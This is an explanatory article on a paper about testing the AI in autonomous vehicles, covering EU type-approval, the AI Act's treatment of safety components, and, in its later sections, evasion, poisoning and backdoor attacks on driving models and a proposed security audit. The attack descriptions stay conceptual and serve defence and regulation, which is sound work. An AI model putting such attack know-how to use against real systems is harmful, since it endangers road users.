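# Fernández Llorca and co-authors on testing the AI in autonomous vehicles

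## The paper, its authors and its method

Before a manufacturer can sell a new vehicle model in the European Union, a public authority has to certify that the model meets the legal requirements. This certification (type-approval) relies partly on tests originally developed for brakes, steering and lights, whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. Newer vehicles also contain artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software trained on large collections of examples to recognise a cyclist or choose a path through traffic. In some vehicles, AI does all of the driving. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) ask how testing has to change as a result. They cover cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness.

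David Fernández Llorca and eleven co-authors wrote the paper. Six of the twelve belong to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the other six come from universities, a German road-research institute and small consultancies. They posted the preprint on 21 February 2024 and published a revised version in the journal *European Transport Research Review* on 25 July 2025. Both versions review existing research, and the authors ran no tests of their own.

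### Why AI is harder to test

Fernández Llorca and co-authors name four characteristics that set AI apart from earlier vehicle technology: unpredictability, opacity, continued learning and a lack of causality. Their introduction does little more than list these, but each one undermines a different assumption behind a test. An engineer can learn a good deal about a brake disc from a few measurements, because it behaves in much the same way under conditions close to those of the test, but AI components give less assurance.

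Unpredictability means that a model can score well on its test data and then do worse on the road, in weather or traffic that its training data did not contain. Opacity means that an inspector cannot tell why a large neural network braked by examining it. Testers therefore work from outside. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) describes current practice as a black-box approach, in which testers measure a vehicle's movements in a limited set of scenarios.

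Any certificate can go out of date if the AI continues to learn after approval. This applies even if the car does not learn as it drives, because a manufacturer that retrains a model and sends out the new version has also changed what the authority approved. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) had already concluded in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* that a substantial change to an AI component may call for a new test.

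The lack of causality is perhaps the most awkward of the four for a tester. A learned model picks up regularities in its data, which may not be the reasons a human driver would give. A car might brake for the standard test dummy because of some feature that real pedestrians lack, in which case passing the test would prove little about how it reacts to them. Fernández Llorca and co-authors warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to the standard targets and it would still react poorly to people with different clothing and appearance.

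Three of the co-authors, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sánchez, had made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief for the Joint Research Centre. They said vehicle tests have to take account of what is specific to AI, because biased data or a failure to generalise can make a vehicle malfunction even without an attacker. Since 2020, a United Nations working party on vehicle rules has been discussing how AI affects those rules.

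### Levels of automation

How much a test must cover depends on how much of the driving the system does. The usual scale for this, from the standards body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | Term in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives | None |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | Driver assistance system (ADAS) |
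| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Driver assistance system (ADAS) |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stands by to take over | Automated driving system (ADS) |
| 4 | Does the same, and reaches a low-risk state unaided if something fails | Rides as a passenger | Automated driving system (ADS) |
| 5 | Does the same under any conditions | Rides as a passenger | Automated driving system (ADS) |

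The authors call a vehicle "automated" at level 3 and "autonomous" at levels 4 and 5, and abbreviate both as AV. Despite the title, they also cover driver assistance.

The scale describes features, so one car can have several levels at once, for instance a level 4 motorway function and a level 5 parking function. Fernández Llorca and Gómez accept the scale as a sound basis but criticise parts of it. The scale leaves open what should happen when a person at level 3 does not respond to a request to take over. They also doubt that level 5 makes sense, technically or legally, since any system will have some conditions it cannot handle. They consider level 3 a perhaps necessary but undesirable step. It is also awkward to test, because the handover between machine and person must be tested as well as the machine.

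### The layers of a driving system

Fernández Llorca and co-authors divide the work done inside the vehicle among what they call operational layers. They say there are "at least seven" but give six headings. They do not explain the number, though they may be counting prediction, which shares a heading with perception, as a separate layer.

When a car approaches a pedestrian crossing where someone is standing at the kerb, the first layer, localisation, establishes where the car is. According to Fernández Llorca and Gómez, satellite positioning gives a rough location, which narrows the search to one part of a detailed digital map that already contains the crossing. Software then matches readings from cameras, laser scanners (LiDAR) and motion sensors against that part of the map, aiming for an error of a few centimetres. Matching did not traditionally involve machine learning, but learned methods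 are becoming common.

Because the map does not include the pedestrian, the car relies on perception, which combines data from several sensors to detect people and vehicles and locate them relative to the car. Prediction then forecasts where she will be over the next few seconds. This is harder than detection because a pedestrian standing in the same posture at the kerb may step forward or keep waiting, and her choice may depend on whether she has seen the car, whether she is with other people and what the car does. The most promising methods for both tasks use deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers.

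Planning uses the car's position, the traffic rules and the forecast to produce a path and a speed profile, in this case a smooth stop before the crossing. Older planners use explicit procedures to search or optimise over possible paths, but learned planners are becoming more common. Control turns the plan into braking and steering, and keeps correcting differences between the planned and actual motion. AI plays a smaller part in control because conventional feedback controllers can do much of the work.

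Human-vehicle interaction covers signals to people inside and outside the car. The car may use a light or a display, or slow early, to show the pedestrian that it is yielding. In a level 3 car, this layer also has to monitor whether the person behind the wheel is fit to take over. The last layer, system management, handles faults and records data, and uses AI only in some places. An investigator would use those records if the car failed to stop.

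The example shows why testing the layers one at a time is not enough. If perception misses the pedestrian, the planner will produce a smooth path over the crossing and the controller will follow it accurately, so both would pass if tested alone. In 2021, Fernández Llorca and Gómez found no clear way to assess trustworthiness across AI systems that depend on one another. The later paper notes a trend towards "end-to-end" learning, in which one network covers several of these steps. This removes some of the problems at the interfaces between layers, but it also leaves testers with fewer points at which to look inside the system.

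Fernández Llorca and Gómez point out that a pedestrian at a crossing who knows that an autonomous car will always stop may step out whenever she likes, which she would be unlikely to risk with a human driver. A dummy that follows a fixed track cannot reproduce this behavior.

### How the paper came about

The division into layers goes back to the 2021 report, which had five of them; the later paper adds system management. In that report Fernández Llorca and Gómez took the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by an EU expert group and applied them to vehicles. The requirements are:

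- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

They broke these into 70 criteria and gave their own qualitative judgement of how urgent each one was. Fernández Llorca and co-authors concede that this breadth left some requirements with too little detail. The later paper covers fewer requirements and discusses methods in more detail. It mainly adds a structure for security audits of AI components, an account of how investigators work after a crash, and ways to search for situations in which trajectory prediction fails.

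The first stage of the new work was an online workshop on 29 and 30 March 2022, with fourteen half-hour talks, questions included. Kriston and colleagues wrote it up. In one talk, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University explained that to calculate something as seemingly simple as the safe distance to the car in front, a system would need information about the tyres and brakes on both cars, the slope, and the road surface under each car. Participants posted questions and answers on a shared online whiteboard, and the organisers analysed the keywords. One conclusion was that the rare situations an autonomous vehicle cannot handle can differ from those a human driver cannot handle, so a test built from cases that are hard for humans may give misleading results.

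The paper inaccurately gives the workshop's attendance as 21 expert academics, each of whom introduced a topic. The workshop report's conclusions put total attendance at 36, from twelve countries. In that report, Kriston and colleagues list 21 people by name, but six of them are organisers from the Joint Research Centre, all of whom co-wrote the paper. Seven of the fifteen invited speakers had affiliations outside universities, including the parts supplier Valeo, the German cybersecurity agency BSI and the US National Transportation Safety Board. No carmaker appears among the named participants. This mix of participants arguably suited the subject better than 21 academics would have.

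For the second stage the organisers selected six experts for more detailed analysis, and the contribution statement in the 2025 article lists their contributions. Kathrin Grosse of EPFL in Lausanne covered security, and Lars Kunze of Oxford covered transparency. Patrick Seiniger of BASt, the German Federal Highway Research Institute, covered approval requirements and tests. Robert Swaim, an experienced accident investigator, covered crash investigation, and Alexandre Alahi, also of EPFL, covered robustness. Nick Reed of the consultancy Reed Mobility covered fairness with Fernández Llorca, who also contributed the introduction and the parts on AI in vehicles and monitoring after sale. The six Joint Research Centre authors devised the project and its general narrative.

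### Two versions

The journal received the manuscript on 27 December 2023 and accepted it on 30 June 2025. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force between those dates. Fernández Llorca and colleagues discuss the Commission's 2021 proposal in the preprint and the adopted law in the article. They also added sections on related work and the study's limitations, a defence of the two-stage method, and the contribution statement to the article.

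The treatment of fairness changed most in substance between the preprint and the article. The preprint's section on it covered only ethical goals for a vehicle's decisions. The article also discusses bias in perception, such as differences in how well detectors find pedestrians of different ages or skin tones.

The article was updated unevenly, so parts of it are older than its July 2025 publication date suggests. The passage on monitoring after sale still cites the 2021 proposal as "the AI Act", and the comparison of software libraries for attacking AI models describes their state in December 2023. A search for the paper's title turns up no published reply, though it might miss criticism inside a later review.

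### Expert opinion as evidence

A workshop followed by individual reviews seems a reasonable method for mapping open problems across several disciplines. A specialist in hidden triggers in neural networks, for example, does not need to run an experiment to report correctly that nobody has a reliable way to detect them. The method cannot show how often perception fails in traffic, or whether an audit of the kind Grosse describes would catch a real attack. The paper's four-level scale sorts reported vulnerabilities by how close an attack has come to a real car, but it does not estimate risk either.

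The authors concede that expert opinion is subjective and open to individual bias. They say that a diverse group helps, but that more diversity would have required a much larger group, which would have been harder to manage. They somewhat understate the problem. According to the contribution statement, most topics rest on one outside specialist, and the authors describe no step at which experts rated claims independently or recorded disagreement. The discussion of how to score trajectory predictions, for instance, relies repeatedly on a 2023 study that Fernández Llorca co-wrote. That is normal in a small field, but it makes the paper less of a collective judgement than readers might expect from a group of 21 experts.

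The workshop report contains a clearer example of the risk. Kriston and colleagues note that fairness drew fewer questions than the other topics and infer a gap in the scientific literature. That gap may well exist, but the smaller number of questions could equally reflect who attended, and most of the talks were on technical subjects.

The 2021 report had already proposed building elements of the AI Act into vehicle approval, and the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a policy brief by the same two researchers, described a "window of opportunity" to do so. The Commission, which had proposed the Act, funded the research through the Joint Research Centre. The authors declare no competing interests and state that their views are not the Commission's official position. This background does not count against the technical reviews, but it means that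 the authors' agreement on the need for AI-specific requirements in vehicle approval is weak evidence of that need.

They also admit that the study has no new empirical data, does not try to model trends over time, and leaves out several requirements of the 2021 framework. These include human agency and oversight, privacy and data governance, and accountability, although the security part touches on leaks of personal data. The most serious omission is probably human oversight, because up to level 3 a person has to supervise or be ready to take over, and because, according to the paper's section on crashes, the two main causes of accidents involving aircraft autopilots are the human interface and a lack of human supervision or misuse.

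## How EU vehicle approval takes in the AI Act

To obtain type-approval for a new car model, a manufacturer applies to a national approval authority. The authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the design and tests sample vehicles. If the model passes, the authority certifies it as a type, and the manufacturer can sell cars of that type without separate approval for each one. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets out this procedure and the rules for market surveillance, in which authorities check vehicles already on sale. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 adds general safety requirements, which also protect pedestrians and cyclists.

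Fernández Llorca and co-authors explain that both regulations leave the detailed technical rules to further acts of the European Commission or to UN regulations. The EU prefers UN regulations because they harmonise requirements worldwide. Some of these rules apply only "if fitted", meaning that a car need not have an automated driving system but must comply with the rules if it has one. Authorities can also exempt a new technology from existing rules if this does not reduce road safety or environmental protection.

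Galassi, Lagrange and colleagues note that the first UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2020, covered only level 3 driving on motorways. The main EU act for vehicles that need no driver is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers could at first use it only for small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year across the EU. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) contains the extra rules for this.

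### Fixed tests and broad requirements

Older vehicle rules typically define a test under a few conditions and what counts as passing it. In an emergency braking test, for example, engineers drive the car towards a target and calculate how much speed it loses. These rules do not specify how the car should behave in situations outside the test.

Newer rules, especially those for driver assistance and automated driving, set requirements across a range of operating conditions and do not limit the cases an authority may test. The Commission and national authorities can also retest production vehicles against the same requirements. Fernández Llorca and co-authors conclude that manufacturers have to design systems that work under varied circumstances.

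The valet-parking rules combine the two approaches. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The rules also list test scenarios in which testers place an object behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, cover a sensor, or cut the wireless link to the car park. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that match the conditions it designed the system for. The authority sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios within those conditions, so the manufacturer cannot know the whole test in advance.

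Broad requirements leave authorities more to interpret. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) offered a first interpretation of the automated driving rules for the Joint Research Centre. The report has a technical commentary and six appendixes of examples and resources, according to CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*. The UN is working on similar guidance. The draft of 15 May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers how to judge whether a simulation is credible and what a manufacturer's safety case should contain.

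### What a dummy can stand for

According to Fernández Llorca and co-authors, the equipment used in track tests can locate a vehicle to within about a centimetre. Robots work the controls of cars that need driver input, and standardised dummies of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles ride on low platforms that a car can run over without damage.

Fernández Llorca and co-authors question whether the dummies adequately represent real road users. Sensors have to detect a dummy, but the dummy also has to resemble road users in whatever respects the system relies on. Without evidence of that resemblance, they argue, excellent results on a track may bring little progress in real traffic. The choice of scenarios needs similar evidence, and showing that scenarios are relevant takes more work as the number of sensors and parameters grows.

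Fernández Llorca and co-authors warn that a manufacturer could tune a car to the standard targets, but at that point they cite no case of a car that stopped for dummies and then failed to stop for people. Manufacturers do have some incentive to tune. Euro NCAP, an independent programme that rates cars beyond the legal minimum, announces its procedures in advance, and manufacturers build the expected results into their development plans. Advance notice can improve the cars, but it also lets engineers know which targets matter.

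The valet-parking rules partly address the criticism. In one scenario, testers randomly place objects in the car's path that are hard for its sensors to detect, for instance because they have a uniform surface or contrast weakly with the background. This tests known weaknesses of sensors but does not show that the car recognises the full variety of people in a car park.

Several other scenarios use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This is odd, because the test object then depends on the ability being tested. Read literally, the definition would allow a manufacturer whose system overlooks small children to propose a larger figure for the test. An authority would presumably refuse, since the duty to avoid all collisions still applies and the authority can add its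 own tests.

### The indirect route from the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" AI systems. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the systems themselves, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws.

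Annex I lists those laws in two groups. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply directly alongside the product's own rules. Motor vehicles are in Section B. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), by the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, explains that the obligations apply to Section B products only once the Commission updates the relevant sector law.

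Until July 2026, only Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112 of the AI Act applied to high-risk AI in vehicles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and changed the list to Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112. Article 60a is new and covers road testing. Article 110 covers collective legal actions by consumers, and Article 111 covers systems already on the market. Articles 8 to 15 are still not on the list, so carmakers have no direct duty to meet them.

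Articles 107 and 109 link the AI Act to vehicle law. Fernández Llorca and co-authors write that the detailed vehicle acts "must be amended to ensure that they incorporate the mandatory requirements", but the legal wording is weaker. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 102 AI Act*, a law firm's online edition of the final provisions, Article 107 adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/858. Under that paragraph, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain delegated acts concerning AI safety components. Article 109 adds an equivalent sentence to Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144. Article 109 matters more for automated driving, because the Commission adopted both the 2022 rules and the valet-parking rules under Article 11.

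This differs from the paper's account in two ways. First, the Commission has to consider the requirements when it adopts an act, but neither article obliges it to reopen an existing act or sets a deadline. Second, the Commission can take a requirement into account and still adapt it, or perhaps omit part of it with good reason. Recital 49 of the AI Act supports this reading, because it provides that the Commission should respect each sector's technical and regulatory features and not interfere with existing approval and enforcement arrangements.

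Fernández Llorca and co-authors' reading is still a fair guess at where the law is heading. According to Recital 27 of the July amendment, sector acts will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. But recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves. The same amendment made a firmer commitment on machinery, moving it from Section A to Section B and giving the Commission specific instructions.

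| | Motor vehicles | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Take the requirements into account when it adopts a relevant act | Adopt acts that reflect the relevant requirements |
| Which AI Act provisions | Articles 8 to 15 | Articles 8 to 15, plus quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting |
| Deadline | None | The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 |

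The Commission has had a duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account since 27 July 2026. The valet-parking rules date from 3 March, before that duty applied, and do not refer to the requirements. Recital 27, written in July, still describes incorporating them into sector acts as a future step. The next revision of the automated driving rules will therefore be a better test of what the duty means in practice.

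The high-risk classification of AI in Annex I products, including vehicles, applies from 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council postponed it partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had by then published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The Commission therefore has few finished standards to draw on if it wants to turn a general requirement such as "robustness" into something a vehicle authority can test.

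### The argument about safety components

Articles 107 and 109 concern only AI systems that are safety components, so how much of a car's software the requirements could cover depends on how that term is defined. The original AI Act defined a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property.

Fernández Llorca and co-authors compare this with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which defines a safety component as a part that the machine does not need in order to function, or one that a normal part could replace. Examples include emergency stop devices and detectors that sense a person nearby. Lift law lists similar parts, including door locks and devices that limit overspeed. In these cases, an engineer can separate the parts that protect people from the parts that make the machine or lift work.

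Fernández Llorca and co-authors argue that an autonomous vehicle has no line between the parts that keep it safe and the parts it needs to drive. For example, a car that cannot perceive pedestrians is unsafe and also cannot drive. They find it intuitive to treat the AI in every operational layer, from localisation to system management, as a safety component, because its failure could injure someone. They consider the parts a car can do without, such as infotainment, irrelevant to safety. The machinery definition of a safety component may therefore not suit autonomous vehicles. A typical passenger car has more than 30,000 parts and a growing number of AI systems, so they ask for a clear statement of which systems count as safety components, and in which contexts.

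The argument works well for self-driving cars but less well for driver assistance. A person can drive a car whose automatic emergency braking is broken, so the braking system resembles the protective devices on a machine. The paper also lists "vehicle warnings" among the functions that are not relevant to safety. That seems wrong for warnings of an imminent collision, because they exist to prevent injury even though the car can drive without them.

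The European Commission has since taken a position that supports Fernández Llorca and co-authors on the central point. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treats the AI Act's definition as independent of those in machinery and lift law. Only that definition matters for classification under the Act, so whether a car could function without the part is irrelevant.

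The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft will need some revision because it predates the July amendment and gives the old list of articles that apply to vehicles.

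### The amended definition

Parliament and the Council changed the definition of "safety component" because, according to recital 7 of the amendment, the old one did not give providers enough clarity and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The amendment adds that a component qualifies on the first ground only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks.

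Recital 7 adds that functions intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience are not safety functions. Two new paragraphs in Article 6 determine which systems are excluded. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation, convenience and similar purposes. A manufacturer could describe most of the software in a modern car as assistance or automation, but paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

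Lane keeping qualifies under one half or the other, however the manufacturer presents it. If the manufacturer presents it as a way to stop a car drifting off the road, its purpose is to prevent harm, so it meets the purpose test. If the manufacturer presents it as a comfort feature, it fails that test but still qualifies under the second half and under paragraph 1b, because a sudden steering error could cause a crash. The European Commission reasons the same way in the draft guidelines, which use lane assistance as an example.

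Trajectory prediction is a less obvious case because the predictor only gives the planner a forecast and does not steer or brake. If it wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, the car may drive on as she steps out. The draft guidelines count incorrect outputs as failures, including misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions, so a predictor that a self-driving car relies on should qualify. A predictor may not qualify if it only smooths the ride in a car with independent collision avoidance. The guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, but they do not specify how far a backup system reduces the danger.

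End-to-end learning also complicates classification, because a single network that turns camera images directly into steering may have no separate predictor to classify. The whole network would then be the safety component, which seems right because it steers the vehicle.

A music recommender falls outside the definition. It has no safety purpose, and if it fails, it plays a song the driver doesn't want. The Commission reaches the same result for a recommender in a connected toy. Under the guidelines, remote possibilities don't count, which would include a driver looking away from the road because of annoyance at bad suggestions. The recommender would need a closer look if it shared software with a display that shows safety warnings.

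The amendment therefore gives Fernández Llorca and co-authors part of what they asked for. It settles the easy cases, and the harder ones cannot be decided by a manufacturer's description. It does not include a list of systems for carmakers, and under the second half of the definition an engineer must still work out what happens when each system fails. The Commission has left open the possibility of more detailed guidance for individual sectors.

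### Testing on public roads

Under Article 60a of the AI Act, added by the European Union's July amendment, member states may let manufacturers test high-risk AI in Section B products in real-world conditions before approval, to check it against Articles 8 to 15. A country that does so must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission before putting it into effect. The framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and each manufacturer must agree a test plan with the competent authority.

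Such trials must comply with vehicle law, though its requirements may not prevent applying the article where the testing depends on it. Countries could already permit road trials under their own laws, but the purpose of these trials is new. It is slightly strange that a carmaker can test a system in traffic against requirements that vehicle law does not yet impose on it.

A trial in ordinary traffic could help with the problem with dummies, since it exposes a system to people whose clothes, size and behaviour nobody selected for the test. It cannot replace track tests, because testers may not create dangerous situations with members of the public, and the rare situations that matter most may not occur during a trial.

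### Is vehicle law enough?

In *Driving AI adoption in automotive* (2025), CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, describes Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144 as stringent frameworks and asks that the AI Act and its guidance not duplicate them. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), a group of associations asked for other sectors with their own product safety rules to move from Section A to Section B, where cars already are. They warned that overlapping documents and assessments could delay certification.

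The EU legislators replied in recital 37 of the July amendment that the high-risk requirements complement product law without duplicating it, because they address risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. Manufacturers can also include AI checks in the risk and quality management they already do. The legislators accepted part of the complaint, acknowledging possible overlaps for machinery and telling the Commission to limit AI Act obligations for Section A products where sector law already protects people equally well.

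The complaint about double assessment is weak for cars at present, because carmakers do not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Duplication could arise later if the Commission copied Articles 8 to 15 into vehicle law without checking what is already there, and the suppliers have a reasonable case for avoiding that. Their argument does not show, however, that the existing rules cover the same risks. The valet-parking rules, for example, cover blocked sensors and failed connections in some detail but have no requirement on training data or bias.

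A carmaker could answer that an authority need not inspect training data if the finished car performs safely under enough conditions. The two sides disagree about whether tests of a vehicle's behaviour can sample the road well enough. If they can, rules about how a manufacturer built the AI add paperwork and perhaps little safety. The paper's account of dummies and scenarios gives reason to doubt that tests can do this, at least for systems that have to recognise people and predict their behaviour. Requirements on data would not solve that problem by themselves, but they would let an authority ask which people the system had learned from, which a track test with a standard dummy cannot show.

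## Experiments that attack or stress the driving AI

Unlike track testers, security researchers try to make a vehicle's AI fail by changing a sign, a road or a set of training images. Fernández Llorca and co-authors review these experiments and propose a security audit for the AI in vehicles.

The industry has a general cybersecurity standard for vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Fernández Llorca and co-authors warn that existing standards may not apply to AI, but the study they cite, by Salay and colleagues, is about ISO 26262, a functional safety standard. The warning is still plausible, because an attacker can fool a trained model even when its software contains no conventional security flaw.

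### Four levels of evidence

The authors' scale for vulnerabilities has four levels:

- **Level I:** researchers show the weakness in an algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
- **Level II:** they show it on a driving task, such as reading traffic signs.
- **Level III:** they also show it on a vehicle or a similar testbed.
- **Level IV:** the weakness affects a vehicle on the road.

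A weakness can appear at level III or IV without anyone having seen it at a lower level.

The paper defines level IV in two ways. In the main text, it requires a reported vulnerability that affects a vehicle on the road, while in a diagram's caption it requires that someone has used the exploit there. Level IV is empty under the caption's definition, because the only road entries are incidents, such as a Tesla's collision with a truck, that the authors think were benign, meaning that no attacker caused them.

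### What attackers change

In an evasion attack, someone changes what a trained model senses so that the model misreads it. A stop sign with a few added marks may still look like a stop sign to a driver while the model classifies it as a yield sign. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data to make the model worse. An attacker also plants a backdoor during training, but the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular pattern on a sign.

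The paper's two tables give a selection of these attacks. Leaving out the benign incidents, they contain the following:

| Type | What the attacker altered | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Traffic sign, with marks like graffiti | Wrong classification | II |
| Evasion | Scene seen by LiDAR, with an added object | Detector missed an object | II |
| Evasion | Road surface, with added lines | Wrong steering | II |
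| Evasion | Feedback from motion sensors | Wrong planned path | II |
| Evasion | Traffic signs | Misreading by a real car | III |
| Poisoning | Training data for sign recognition | Lower accuracy | II |
| Poisoning | Training data for a route planner | Poor choice of route | II |
| Backdoor | Training data for sign recognition | Misread signs when the trigger appeared | II |
| Backdoor | LiDAR training data (two studies) | Misclassified objects | II |
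| Backdoor | Training of a traffic-control system | Traffic jam when the trigger appeared | II |
| Backdoor | Training data for lane detection | Wrong lanes on a small test vehicle | III |

Nine of the eleven entries are at level II. Fernández Llorca and co-authors consider ordinary poisoning unlikely to reach the road, because it makes a model visibly worse and the manufacturer would probably notice. Backdoors worry them more, because a model with a backdoor scores well in normal tests and nobody has a reliable way to detect one. They knew of no poisoning incident outside research.

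Data leakage is a different kind of threat, in which someone extracts information from a model, such as personal data from the training set or enough detail to copy the model. The privacy risk grows when a manufacturer combines data from many customers' cars to train a shared model, since researchers have reconstructed complete training examples in similar arrangements. It is unclear whether anyone could recover usable video this way. Fernández Llorca and co-authors found no reports of private data leaking directly from autonomous vehicles, or of anyone stealing a model from one.

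### Tests on commercial cars

Since Fernández Llorca and co-authors compiled their tables, researchers have tried evasion attacks on several commercially available cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading US brands. They drove each car at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on a rooftop car park to see whether it would miss them. They used three published attack methods that had fooled unfamiliar AI models used in research about half the time.

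Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.7%.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. These cars kept the sign for as long as the researchers tested, up to a minute, and cleared it only after passing its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but needs only one success to make the car see a sign that does not exist.

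Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and stores the sign once it detects it. An attack that has a 90% chance of hiding a real sign each time succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. A fake sign that has only a 10% chance of working each time succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. When Wang and colleagues took this storage into account, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

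A later test of fake signs was much more successful. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, generated images that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign readers classify as traffic signs. They report a 97% success rate against the commercial sign readers of two leading car brands. This fits the explanation about stored signs, but the two studies used different attack methods, so storage may not explain the whole difference.

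The 97% figure measures how often the cars misread an image, not how often they would brake. Ma and colleagues, however, caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time in simulation. Both studies belong at level III because researchers staged the attacks. They make the threat to driver assistance more concrete than the paper's tables do, but neither documents a malicious attack in traffic.

### The proposed audit

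Fernández Llorca and co-authors propose a three-part audit. Auditors would first check the model's design, including how the developer used data and whether any formal guarantee makes sense for the vehicle. They would then test the model's robustness within the whole system, and finally whether its defences work there. Auditors would have to check every production model for backdoors. Checking whether others could copy the model would be optional, since that risk falls mainly on the company.

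Fernández Llorca and co-authors want auditors to have full (white-box) access to a carmaker's model so that they can study the worst case. An outside attacker would probably not know how the model works, but someone might steal the design, and attacks that use inside knowledge are generally stronger. Because the models are commercially valuable, the auditor would have to be an independent third party bound to confidentiality.

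Fernández Llorca and co-authors also want the tests kept secret, so that developers cannot tune a model to pass them. ART, the largest of the public software libraries they compare, contained only 41 evasion attacks in December 2023, and a developer could train against all of them. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a secret test was any good, a problem the co-authors do not discuss.

Detailed audit reports would partly make up for this. Auditors would explain their choice of attacks and settings, and give the model's accuracy with and without an attack. They would also report basic checks that larger changes to an image cause more errors and that very large ones reduce the model's accuracy to chance. If a check fails, the attack is probably faulty, and a good score is weak evidence that the model can withstand attacks. The authors want the audit repeated after major updates to the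 model or advances in attack methods.

#### Measuring a change

Auditors also have to decide how much an attacker may change. Researchers usually set this limit with a mathematical measure called a norm. The L0 norm counts how many values changed, and the L∞ (L-infinity) norm gives the largest change to any single value.

Take four pixels that each have a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255:

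| Altered pixels | L0 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 220, 100, 100 | 1 | 120 |
| 103, 97, 103, 97 | 4 | 3 |

The change in the top row is like a small sticker, and the one below it is like faint noise over the whole image. Limiting L∞ to 8 would allow the noise but exclude the sticker, while limiting L0 to 1 would do the reverse. A model can therefore pass under one limit and still be vulnerable under the other. Fernández Llorca and co-authors say researchers have not agreed on which norms suit autonomous cars. LiDAR needs different measures, because a realistic attack on it adds a physically consistent object.

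#### Testing the whole system

A vehicle may not be secure even if every component passes its tests. The same error rate in a sign reader can make an attack on the car nearly hopeless or very likely to succeed, depending on how the rest of the system stores signs. A planner might also ignore a brief false detection, or stop the car suddenly because of it.

Fernández Llorca and co-authors suggest two ways to test a system with several AI components, though they found little research on either. Auditors can test each component alone and then again as engineers combine them, or they can test the complete system first and look at components only if it fails.

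Their tables include no attacks on driving models built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. For these models, it seems better to start by testing the complete system, because one network may do the work of several components. Pixel norms may also be a poor guide to an attack's strength if the model reads and responds to words in a scene, since a short piece of text can have a much larger effect than its size suggests.

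### Is evasion a security problem?

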